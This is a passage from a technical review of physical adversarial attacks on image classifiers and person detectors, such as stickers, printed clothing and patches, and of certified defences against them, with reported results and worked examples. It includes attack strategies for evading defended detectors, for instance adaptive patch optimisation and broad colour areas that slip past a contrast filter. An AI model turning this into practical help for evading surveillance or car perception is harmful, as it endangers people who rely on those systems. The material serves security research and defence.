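Defenders might object that they had designed and tested their methods for patches, not clothes. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, an attack outside a defence's stated limits does not refute it, which would support the defenders if they had stated such limits. If the only limit is that the attack should look ordinary, someone has to judge whether the clothes do. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not try to make the clothes look natural, so a guard might well stop the wearer.

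### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned the existing attacks against earlier systems, so an attack that fails against a new defence may only need adjusting. Some defences distort the gradients that an attack follows. The attack then fails even though images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who knows about the distortion can find them another way. Carlini and colleagues call success against attackers who ignore the defence "necessary but not sufficient". They want defenders to try adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the particular defence.

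In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a patch of curved lines that makes vision-language models for infrared cameras misidentify a person. The patch succeeded in 94.33% of cases on an undefended model and in 15.33% after adversarial training on that patch. When the researchers optimised the patch again for the retrained model, success rose to 78.00%.

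Three of the researchers behind the clothes test have since built a defence and attacked it themselves. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that separates fine detail from coarser detail and blurs areas where the contrast is unusually strong at any scale. An adversarially trained detector then looks for people. Its training is meant to protect it against weak patterns that the filter doesn't blur.

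They tried three adaptive attacks with a patch. The figures are average precision, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Adaptive attack | Filter with ordinary detector | Filter with adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the gradient through filter and detector | 71.68% | 90.04% |
| Also penalise the contrast that the filter measures | 71.85% | 88.00% |
| Use a brightness range too narrow to trigger the filter | 58.78% | 92.71% |

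The narrow range did the most damage to the filter with an ordinary detector and the least to the full defence. A tester therefore cannot choose the strongest attack in advance and use it on every defence.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues report results for the strongest attack they found. With their full defence, average precision had a mean of 68.69% across two kinds of patch and two kinds of clothing, compared with 46.96% for the best earlier method and 96.12% without an attack. Camouflage clothing lowered average precision the most, to 54.64%.

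The researchers prove that small changes to pixels produce only weak signals in the filter, then wrongly conclude that weak signals must come from small changes. Dyeing a white shirt evenly black changes every pixel on it by nearly the full range, yet creates no contrast inside the shirt for the filter to detect. An attacker might therefore try broad areas of colour with soft edges. The researchers also only simulated the adaptive attacks. Their tests on real clothing used existing videos of clothes that nobody had designed to beat this defence.

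### The value of raising the attacker's cost

A defence can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can beat it, since many attackers will copy a published design and give up if it fails. If nine in ten attackers wear clothes made for the undefended detector, and one in ten makes clothes for the adversarially trained one, then on the figures above the trained detector would miss attackers in 0.9 × 5.47% + 0.1 × 76.56% = 12.6% of frames. The undefended detector would miss people wearing the clothes made for it in 96% of frames. The defence also forces the skilled attacker to find out which detector is in use, or to design for several at once.

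This protection lasts only while the better design is hard to get. If one person posts the pattern online, all ten attackers can print it and the rate rises to 76.56%. The set designed jointly for several detectors worked as well as the specialised one against the undefended detector and only 12 points worse against the adversarially trained one.

The faster version of rectangle training also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by 2.87 points, while raising it by 59 points on stop signs under the strongest sticker attack. Unless errors under attack do much more harm than ordinary ones, the training is worthwhile under Goodfellow's rule for weighing such losses and gains only if attackers have altered more than 4.6% of signs (2.87/61.87).

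Anyone who justifies a defence by the effort it demands of attackers should measure that effort. Wu and colleagues partly do this by varying the number of attack steps. Increasing the steps from 10 to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of their best sign classifier only from 92% to 90.5%. But computing time is a small part of the work in a physical attack, and an attacker who can choose a larger sticker may not need the extra steps.

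## Why a human judgement is hard to turn into a formal specification

To rule out attacks that nobody has tried, a defender needs a proof, which researchers call a certificate. For a classifier $f$, a picture $x$ with true label $y$ and an admissible set $S(x)$, a certificate is a proof that

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

For the toy classifier that outputs "panda" when a weighted total is above zero, the proof that small pixel changes cannot alter the label is very short. The classifier weights each of 10,000 pixels by +0.01 or −0.01, and the total for one photograph is 1.2. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the total can fall by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × $\epsilon$ = 100$\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the total stays at 0.2 or above, so every permitted picture keeps the label "panda", although nobody has looked at any of them. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, no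 such proof exists, because the attack described earlier succeeds.

A certificate applies to one picture, so Carlini and colleagues point out that certifying a set of test pictures proves nothing about any other picture, such as the next one a car's camera takes. They still prefer proofs to tests where both are possible. But in 2019 the estimated robustness of the best defences without proofs was often orders of magnitude better than anyone could prove.

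### From "ordinary" to a formula

The toy proof works because the $l_\infty$ ball has a formula, from which one can calculate the worst case. The physical attacks lack such a formula, and the argument that this puts them out of reach of existing proofs has five steps:

1. A proof about every picture in $S(x)$ needs $S(x)$ in a form that a program can reason about.
2. For the stickers, the textures and the eyeglasses, $S(x)$ is whatever a person would accept as ordinary.
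3. That verdict has no known formula, and it varies with the observer, the time and the place.
4. The known proxies leave out changes that people would accept, let in changes that they would not, or both.
5. The path from the object to the camera's pixels is itself only approximated.

If all this is right, existing proofs concern a proxy and not the threat that the attack's designers described.

An attacker needs human judgement on only one pair of glasses, which a few raters can give in a minute, while a defender needs it on every possible picture. A colour picture 32 pixels square, with 256 levels for each of its 3,072 numbers, can take $256^{3072}$ forms, or about $10^{7398}$. The bird-or-bicycle contest could use human judges instead of a formula only because they just had to judge the pictures that attackers submitted.

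Human judgement also varies with the observer and the setting, for audio as well as images. Gilmer and colleagues consider attacks on home voice assistants and ask how much less suspicious people would find a slightly altered recording than a short burst of unintelligible noise. They answer that it depends on where the device is used.

A defender can remove some of this vagueness by choosing a rule, for example that a sign is acceptable if at most 5 of 100 drivers who pass it in daylight would report it. The rule makes $S(x)$ definite, but it doesn't give a program a way to determine which signs $S(x)$ contains.

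Even with a perfect formula for acceptable stickers, a proof would also have to cover every camera view of them, and "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" could only approximate the range of views for its 3D-printed turtle.

### Pixel distances that are too strict and too loose

A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 could be part of a finely striped shirt. Shifting the pattern by one pixel turns the row into 1, 0, 1, 0. Every pixel has changed by 1, so the $l_\infty$ distance is the largest possible, but a person sees the same stripes. If all four pixels are set to 0.5 instead, the distance from the original row is only 0.5, but the stripes disappear.

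A ball of radius 0.5 therefore includes the plain grey row but excludes the shifted stripes. Including the stripes requires a radius of 1, and a ball that large contains every possible picture. Few photographs are as extreme as this, but a small shift also causes large changes in pixel values along any sharp edge.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the $l_p$ ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, according to Gilmer and colleagues. The ball lets researchers assign labels to pictures that no person has labelled, by assuming that any picture close enough to a picture of a panda also shows a panda. That assumption fails if the ball is large enough to contain pictures of something else.

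*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a published certificate already covered changes large enough to alter which digit a person sees. For each digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the researchers' program searched for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

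Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the picture chose the same new digit.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Digits that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |
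| As few pixels as possible (about 25) | Program | 55% |

The network tested on the altered digits had a certificate for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, which covered 87% of the test digits. On the 100 digits that the program had altered, the network gave the original label in 96% of cases but matched the human label in only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the human label in 12% of cases, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

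The proof is correct. It guarantees that the network will still classify a certain 3 as a 3 after any change within the limit, even a change that turns the digit into a 5.

Training against larger pixel changes made this kind of error more common. Among the digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network's label matched people's new label on 33%, and the label from a network adversarially trained for that limit matched on none. These percentages come from few pictures, but the other defended networks also did worse than the undefended one.

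Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and the dataset has few ambiguous shapes that fall between digits. A network can therefore rely on crude clues such as the number of bright pixels. Tramèr and colleagues note that this count predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and remains predictive under changes of 0.4 per pixel.

The evidence for photographs consists of examples rather than a full experiment, because nobody in 2020 could train a photograph classifier to withstand changes as large as the ones shown. In one example, a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, and the new image is at an $l_2$ distance of 19 from the original. Random noise of the same size left the bird easy to recognise. A classifier should keep its label when the noise is added and change it when the pineapple appears, but a limit on $l_2$ distance either allows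 both changes or forbids both.

Changing the radius does not help. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true class. A ball around $x$ with a radius smaller than $\epsilon^*(x)$ leaves out harmless changes such as the shifted stripes, and a ball with a larger radius contains pictures that deserve another label. Avoiding both errors requires a distance that agrees with human labels.

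### Impossible, missing or too expensive

The difficulty could mean that no specification of $S(x)$ can exist, that none exists yet, or that one exists but is impractical to check. Researchers don't always make clear which of these they mean. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, mention the adversarial glasses and graffiti and write that real-world attacks can be "virtually impossible to write down as a formal set of equations".

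The evidence does not show that a specification is impossible. The number of possible pictures is enormous but finite. Once a defender has fixed the observers, the place and a rule such as "95 out of 100 drivers must agree", each picture either passes or fails. A list of all the pictures that pass would be a specification, though nobody could compile it. People also make these judgements in a second or two, so some procedure for making them exists.

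Tramèr and colleagues prove that one part of the task, building a distance aligned with human labels, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could take one labelled picture of each kind of road sign, measure how far a new photograph is from each, and give it the label of the nearest. That label would always be right, so a defender could use this method in the car instead of the old classifier.

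This result concerns a distance that must rank all pictures correctly, while a certificate only needs to describe the pictures that an attacker could make from one original. It also covers only whether the object keeps its class, and not how hard it would be to specify which stickers would make a passer-by suspicious.

The formula for an $l_p$ ball fits on one line, and the main obstacle is the computation needed to check a network against it. Carlini and colleagues describe exact checking as often intractable even for modestly sized networks. Faster computers and better algorithms would help with that, but not with graffiti, because the program would still have no condition to check.

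The evidence suggests that no adequate specification exists yet for the three physical attacks. That evidence comes from attempts made between 2020 and 2023, so it doesn't rule out a later success. Those attempts and two ways of managing without a specification each solve part of the problem.

### Proving more than is needed

A defender does not have to know $S(x)$ exactly, because a proof for any larger set that contains all of $S(x)$ also covers $S(x)$. This would make most of the vagueness harmless, since nobody would have to decide the borderline cases.

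However, the larger set must not contain pictures that should have a different label, and this strictly limits the radius of an $l_\infty$ ball. If a stop sign and a speed-limit sign are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, the picture halfway between them lies within $\epsilon$ of both, so certificates for both signs would require the classifier to give that picture two labels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no two pictures are more than 1 apart, so at $\epsilon = 0.5$ no classifier can have certificates for two pictures of different classes. A white sticker on a red sign changes some pixel values by nearly 1, which puts the altered picture far outside any ball that a certificate could cover.

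Gilmer and colleagues ran into the same limit when they altered the backgrounds of handwritten digits. Their changes were so large that any $l_p$ ball wide enough to include them would also contain other digits.

A limit on area works better than a limit on pixel distance. A small rectangle, whatever its colours, seldom turns a stop sign into a different sign, and certified defences against patches rely on this. But the defender has to claim that people would notice any larger change. Simulated rust can cover a whole sign, and printed clothes can cover most of a person. Human raters have to judge whether people would accept such changes, and the value of the proof depends on their judgement.

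### A distance learned by a network

If pixel distances match human perception badly, a learned distance may match it better. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used one called LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the numbers that an image network computes inside its layers. With $\phi(x)$ for the list of those numbers after rescaling, the distance is

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

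and the attacker may make any picture with $d(x, x') \le \epsilon$.

The rescaling gives the vector of values at each position in a layer a length of 1. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an altered picture produces (6, 8) at the same position, that also becomes (0.6, 0.8), so the position adds nothing to the distance. If it produces (4, 3) instead, that becomes (0.8, 0.6), and the position does add to the distance. The distance therefore depends much more on which features the network detects at a position than on how strongly it detects them.

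To check LPIPS distance against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants two pictures for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether they were the same. The pairs came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, and called identical pictures different only 4.1% of the time. The average LPIPS distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

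That correlation compares averages for whole attacks. If people call 30% of an attack's pictures different, the change may be obvious to everyone in some pictures and invisible in others, and the average does not show whether LPIPS can distinguish the two kinds. A certificate would need the distance to be right for each picture.

Training against this wider set protected networks better. Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks on photographs from 100 classes and measured how often each was right under all five attacks, none of which their method had used in training. Their network was right in 32.5% of cases, compared with 12.3% after $l_2$ training and 0.5% after $l_\infty$ training. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for a network with ordinary training. When they searched for the worst picture within the LPIPS limit itself, accuracy fell to 2.4%.

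A specification exists here, but calculating that worst case exactly would take too much computation, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximated it and give no certificate. The specification also does not describe the physical threat. The participants judged whether they could see any difference, while the stickers on the stop sign were visible by design. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves place visible patches outside the set they are trying to describe.

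A learned distance is also a neural network, and attackers can fool it like any other. *LipSim* (2023) shows this experimentally for DreamSim, then the leading learned measure of how similar two pictures look to people. It proposes a replacement built on a network whose output never changes by more than its input does, so a small change to the pixels provably cannot cause a large jump in the measured distance. Researchers still have to measure how well the distance agrees with people's judgements, because the proof does not cover that.

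### A set learned from pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter avoid writing a formula by learning the set from examples. They collect pairs of pictures, each consisting of an original and an altered version. A generator $g$ takes an original picture $x$ and a list of numbers $z$, called a code, and produces an altered picture. The learned set is

$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

During training, a second network takes both pictures in a pair and compresses the alteration into a code, and the generator must rebuild the altered picture from that code. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard distribution, so most of them fall within a ball of moderate size. Wong and Kolter prove that, if training goes well enough, the set of pictures generated from this ball will contain close approximations of the altered pictures.

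This turns an awkward set of pictures into a ball of codes, so existing $l_2$ methods apply. Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing, but added the noise to the code instead of the pixels. They tested it on small photographs with 12 kinds of damage, including fog, blur and heavy JPEG compression. With the strongest noise, they could certify 39.4% of test pictures up to a radius of 3.9, which covers about half of the codes for real damage. They could certify none at a radius of 10.2, which covers three quarters. Most blurred and compressed pictures fall within the smaller radius, but those with fog, frost and snow lie further out.

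Wong and Kolter's other main test used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of lighting. A network had to name the material, such as fabric or paper, at every pixel. It was right for 30.7% of pixels when the lighting changed, and they could certify 12.4% at a radius that covers half of the lighting codes. Both figures are low, but the certificate covers a real-world change that nobody had written down as an equation.

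The learned set also has errors. At the largest radius, some of the worst-case lighting cast dark shadows that hid the objects, so the set included images that a network could not fairly be expected to interpret.

It also contains only approximations of the real altered pictures. The approximation error was 0.005 for the damaged photographs. If that is a mean squared difference on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$, or about 18/255. Attacks with changes of 8/255 can completely defeat an undefended network, so a certificate for the approximate picture does not guarantee the right label for the real one.

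Wong and Kolter did not try stickers or glasses. For graffiti, a defender would need photographs of the same signs before and after vandals had marked them, and would have to keep only the cases that passers-by ignored. People would still make the judgement, but while collecting the data. The vandals would not have been trying to fool a classifier, so a generator trained on their graffiti might reproduce scrawled names well but leave out the neat black and white rectangles that the attackers actually used.

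### What sampling can guarantee

A defender might give up on proof and settle for a low failure rate. If each attack drawn at random succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent attacks is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

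If 300 sampled attacks all fail, the success rate is probably no higher than about 1%, since at a 1% success rate the chance of 300 failures in a row is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the defender sampled the attacks. To draw 300 acceptable sticker designs at random, someone must first decide which designs are acceptable and how likely each one is, so the defender still needs a specification, now as a probability distribution. Sampling from a collection of existing graffiti gives a bound only for graffiti like that in the collection.

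The bound also does not apply to attackers who choose their design. In the toy panda classifier, changing each pixel by 0.02 in a random direction typically moves the total by 0.02. The label changes only if the total falls by 1.2, and the chance of that is below 1 in $10^{780}$. A tester who tried a billion random changes would see no failures and could correctly report a failure rate of at most three in a billion, but an attacker who follows the gradient succeeds on the first attempt with changes of the same size.

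Goodfellow makes a similar point in his paper with Gilmer and colleagues. For a given picture, the one-step attack produces a single altered version, a vanishingly small part of the ball, yet for most undefended networks that version is very likely to cause an error. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

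Randomised smoothing also uses random samples, which is why each of Wong and Kolter's certificates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. But those samples measure how the classifier behaves under noise, and a theorem turns that measurement into a guarantee for every code in the ball, including the worst one. Without a set like the ball, to which such a theorem applies, 300 failures give no guarantee about the worst case.

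Sampling is more useful when the attacker's choice is already fixed. If many people copy a sticker design posted online, a defender can print the design and photograph it 300 times, with the distance, angle and lighting chosen at random from a defined range. If the classifier labels all 300 photographs correctly, its error rate for that design under those conditions is probably below 1%. The same test works for natural wear such as rust and fading.

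## What certified defences cover

A defender can prove things about stickers by replacing "a sticker nobody minds" with "any pixels inside a region of limited size". Write $r$ for a grid that has 1 inside the region and 0 everywhere else, and $R$ for all the regions the attacker may choose from. The admissible set is then

$$S(x) = \{\,(1-r)\cdot x + r\cdot z \;:\; r\in R,\ z \text{ any picture}\,\}$$

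with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Nobody has to judge whether the sticker resembles graffiti, because the attacker may put anything at all inside the region. The program only needs to know how large the region can be.

The toy panda classifier, with weights of ±0.01 and a total of 1.2, shows why limiting a patch's size is enough to guarantee that the label won't change. Repainting one pixel changes the total by at most 0.01. A 10 by 10 pixel patch can lower the total by at most 1, to 0.2, so the label stays "panda" regardless of the patch's content or position. For an 11 by 11 pixel patch, the limit is 1.21, which exceeds the total, so this proof fails.

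### Bounds carried through the network

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, gave the first such proof for real networks. They began by breaking two defences that had no proof. One, which smooths areas of sharp contrast, kept 78% accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering about 2% of the picture. Its accuracy fell to 14% when the attack took the smoothing into account.

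Their own method is called interval bound propagation. For a patch in a known place, every pixel inside it may have any value from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its own value. The program works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could reach, then does the same for the next layer, and so on to the scores at the end. If a layer computes $Wz + b$ and its inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, its outputs lie between

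$$W\,\frac{u+l}{2} + b \;-\; |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W\,\frac{u+l}{2} + b \;+\; |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2}$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. For example, a unit computes $2a - c$, where $a$ is a pixel in the patch and $c$ is a pixel outside it with the value 0.4. The middle of its range is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, and it can move 2 × 0.5 = 1 in either direction, so its output lies between −0.4 and 1.6.

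No patch in a given place can change the label if the lowest possible score for the true label is above the highest possible score for any other label. A program repeats this calculation for every place the patch could be. A 5 by 5 pixel patch fits into a 32 by 32 pixel picture in 28 × 28 = 784 places.

These bounds are safe but loose, because the program does not account for different units depending on the same pixels. If two units both copy one pixel of the patch, their difference is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so Chiang and colleagues had to train their networks specially to keep the bounds tight.

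On MNIST digits, Chiang and colleagues certified 91.6% of test images against a 2-by-2-pixel patch and 62.0% against a 5-by-5 patch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they certified 30.3% against the 5-by-5 patch with their best network. That network classified only 47.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, while the same design reaches about 89% with ordinary training. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

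### Votes from small pieces

Other defenders split the picture into small pieces, classify each piece separately and choose the label with the most votes. A small patch can overlap only a few pieces. If it overlaps at most $t$ of them and the winning label leads by more than $2t$ votes, the patch cannot change the label, because each changed vote can at most take one from the winner and add one to the runner-up.

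A picture 32 pixels wide can be cut into 32 overlapping vertical bands, each four pixels wide, with the last bands continuing at the left edge. A patch five pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. If the classifier labels 25 bands "stop sign" and seven "speed limit", the attacker can change at most eight of those labels, so "stop sign" still wins by 17 to 15. If the split is 24 to eight, the attacker can force a tie.

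De-randomised Smoothing uses bands of this kind. *PatchGuard* (2020) applies the idea inside the network, using internal features that each depend on only a small area of the picture. In both methods, each vote is based on a small part of the picture, which is often not enough to tell one breed of dog from another. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, no method of this family classified much more than 55% of unaltered pictures correctly, when ordinary networks were already above 80%.

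### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) keeps the ordinary network. It covers part of the picture with a blank square, called a mask, and runs the classifier to get a label, then moves the mask and repeats. Since the patch's location is unknown, the defence spaces the masks so that one of them covers the whole patch wherever it lies.

Along one side of a picture $n$ pixels long, with a patch at most $p$ pixels long and $k$ masks, the step $s$ from one mask to the next and the length $m$ of each mask are

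$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The patch can start at $n-p+1$ different pixels, and the first formula shares these out among the masks. The second makes each mask long enough to hold the patch at any of the $s$ starting points in its share.

In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32 by 32 patch can start at 193 positions along each side. With six masks along each side, the spacing $s$ is 193/6 rounded up, which is 33, and the mask width $m$ is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back so that it ends at the edge. The mask at 33 covers every patch that starts between 33 and 65, and the mask at 66 covers those that start between 66 and 98. Six positions in each direction make 36 masks, each four times the area of the patch.

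To certify a picture whose true label is known and which carries no patch, a program tries every mask alone and every pair of masks. That is 36 + 630 = 666 maskings. If the classifier gives the right label all 666 times, no patch of up to 32 by 32 pixels can change the answer that the defence gives. The defence itself works like this:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks alone. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
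2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the second-round labels match the first-round label, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this check, it returns the majority label.

When an attacker puts a patch on a certified picture, at least one mask covers the patch completely. With that mask applied, the picture is identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so the classifier gives the right label. The 36 labels in step 1 therefore cannot all agree on a wrong one. In step 2, a wrong minority label cannot pass, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label. In step 3, the majority could be wrong only if the right label were in the minority, but then the mask that covers the patch would have passed step 2. The proof does not depend on how the attacker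 chose the pixels, so it holds against an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

The figures below are for a square patch covering 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image or 2% of an ImageNet image. All rows except the first come from Xiang and colleagues and use a vision transformer as the classifier.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, certified |
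|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 47.8% | 30.3% | – | – |
| De-randomised Smoothing | 83.9% | 56.2% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 83.9% | 47.3% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 98.7% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 62.1% |

Without a defence, the same transformer classifies 84.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so the masks lower ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. The delay is a bigger drawback. With 36 masks, the defence took 672 milliseconds per picture in the researchers' tests, and a car at 10 metres per second travels almost seven metres in that time. A faster setting with fewer and larger masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) saves time another way, by masking the features partway through a network instead of the picture.

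### Signs, photographs and detectors since then

Traffic signs were much harder to certify than photographs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of the signs on one network and 4.8% on another. A mask near the edge of the picture caused an error on about 3% of signs, but each of the four masks over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test could be certified on the smaller network.

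The researchers then trained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the central ones. This raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0%. The proof stays valid because only the classifier changed. They also attacked the better network with digital patches optimised against the classifier without its defence. With the defence in place, it classified 85.7% of the signs correctly. Its accuracy against the best possible patch on those 2,000 signs is therefore between 60.0%, the certified minimum, and 85.7%, the accuracy under this attack.

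*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser and 64.9% for the best earlier variant it cites. The defence needs only one round of masks, placed so densely that six of them cover any patch. If the labels predicted under the masks disagree and one label occurs exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The published theorems prove that enough masks cover every patch, but not that the rule then picks the right label. The patch stays visible under all the other masks, and an attacker who can control those labels might also give a wrong label exactly six votes. Without a proof that rules this out, the 75.5% is hard to accept as certified accuracy.

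A further problem for a car on the road is that a certificate starts from a clean picture, which the car never receives. PatchCleanser's check always fails on a picture that already carries a successful patch, because the right mask changes the label from wrong to correct. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) certifies such pictures directly. It tests up to four masks at once, to allow for a second patch on top of the first. The paper reports a certified accuracy of 35.1% on attacked ImageNet pictures, for a patch 16 pixels wide, a quarter of the area in the example above. Its theory assumes that the incoming picture carries at most one patch.

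Some certificates guarantee only a warning, which is weaker than guaranteeing the correct label but easier to achieve. Zhou, Wei and colleagues study this kind of certificate, which guarantees that the system will detect every harmful patch on a certified picture, in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025). In a comparison by Xiang and colleagues, an older warning system reached 74.3% on ImageNet, though it lost some accuracy on ordinary images. But an attacker can set off the alarm at will, and a driverless car still needs a way to respond to a sign that triggers it.

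Most real systems also have to handle several objects in one picture. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends these certificates to classifiers that list everything in a picture, by treating each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question. Detectors, which also report where each object is, are harder to protect. *DetectorGuard* (2021) reports that, against attackers who use two patches of 32 by 32 pixels to hide an object, its guarantee held in 3.1% to 27.3% of cases, depending on where the patches lay relative to the object. The test covered 50 pictures and assumed a detector that makes no mistakes on clean ones. These figures are estimates, not proofs, because two patches can occupy more than $10^{10}$ pairs of positions and the researchers checked only some of them.

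### Certificates over camera position and light

Another family of certificates covers changes in viewing conditions while the object itself stays the same. The program has to handle only a few numbers, such as angle, distance or brightness, each within a stated range, rather than thousands of free pixels.

For flat objects, one can calculate exactly how the picture changes when the camera moves. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) does this for scenes such as road markings and traffic signs. A homography is the distortion that turns a square sign into a lopsided four-sided shape when the camera views it from the side. The method calculates a limit on how fast each pixel can change as the camera moves. If a pixel has the value 0.40 at a tilt of 2° and cannot change by more than 0.05 per degree, it stays between 0.35 and 0.45 from 1° to 3°. With such limits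 for every pixel, a verifier can check the network much as Chiang and colleagues did for patches. The method uses sloping limits, which, unlike fixed ones, account for all the pixels moving together. Its main case study, a classifier for airport runways, was vulnerable to camera motion, and the paper calls robustness to such motion an open problem.

Randomised smoothing is a different approach, in which the defence rotates the picture by many random angles and returns the most frequent label. To make this work, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, had to account for the way rotation blends pixels. A shift causes the same problem. If a row of five pixels, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, is shifted right by half a pixel, each pixel becomes the average of itself and its left neighbour, which gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-step gives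 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas one whole step gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Two small rotations likewise produce a different picture from one large rotation, so a proof that treats them as the same is wrong. Fischer and colleagues bound this error in several ways, and the strength of the guarantee depends on which bound the defender uses.

*TSS* (2020) avoids the problem for shifts by allowing only whole-pixel shifts, which it combines with changes of brightness, contrast and blur. Like other smoothing certificates, each of these certificates has a small chance of being wrong.

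Lighting and weather also allow a simpler description. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) lets the user supply a few example pictures, such as a scene in bright and in dim light or with dust on the lens, and covers every blend of them. A blend of a bright and a dim photograph looks much like the scene in medium light, but blending photographs taken from two angles produces a double exposure rather than the view from an angle in between. The paper leaves camera motion to future work and says existing methods for it cover only a very limited range. Even for lighting, the results can be modest, as Wong and Kolter found with their learned set of lighting changes.

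All these proofs assume that the object's surface doesn't change. A certificate that a clean stop sign keeps its label across views from 0° to 10° does not apply to the same sign with a sticker on it. To cover both the sticker and the change in view, the defender would need a patch certificate for every view in the range.

### Stickers of unknown number and size

Of the three founding attacks, the sticker attack comes closest to what patch certificates cover. The proof allows the sticker's pixels to take any values, so the defender doesn't have to model the printer or how light falls on the ink, which gave the attackers much trouble. But the proof assumes that the pixels outside the sticker stay exactly the same. A slightly larger mask can handle blur at the sticker's edges, but a large white sticker may also make the camera reduce its exposure, which would darken the whole picture and violate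 that assumption.

An attacker can most easily break the assumption that the patch fits in a single small region. Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers at once, and a square that encloses both the LOVE and HATE stickers covers most of the sign. *PatchGuard* has the same difficulty with patches that are far apart, because the merged region becomes too large to defend well.

PatchCleanser can treat several stickers separately, but it certifies a picture against $K$ stickers only if the classifier gives the right label under every combination of up to $2K$ masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations to check for one sticker, 66,711 for two and about 41 million for four. The extra masks also hide more of the picture. Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% of 500 ImageNet pictures against one patch covering 2% of the picture, and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

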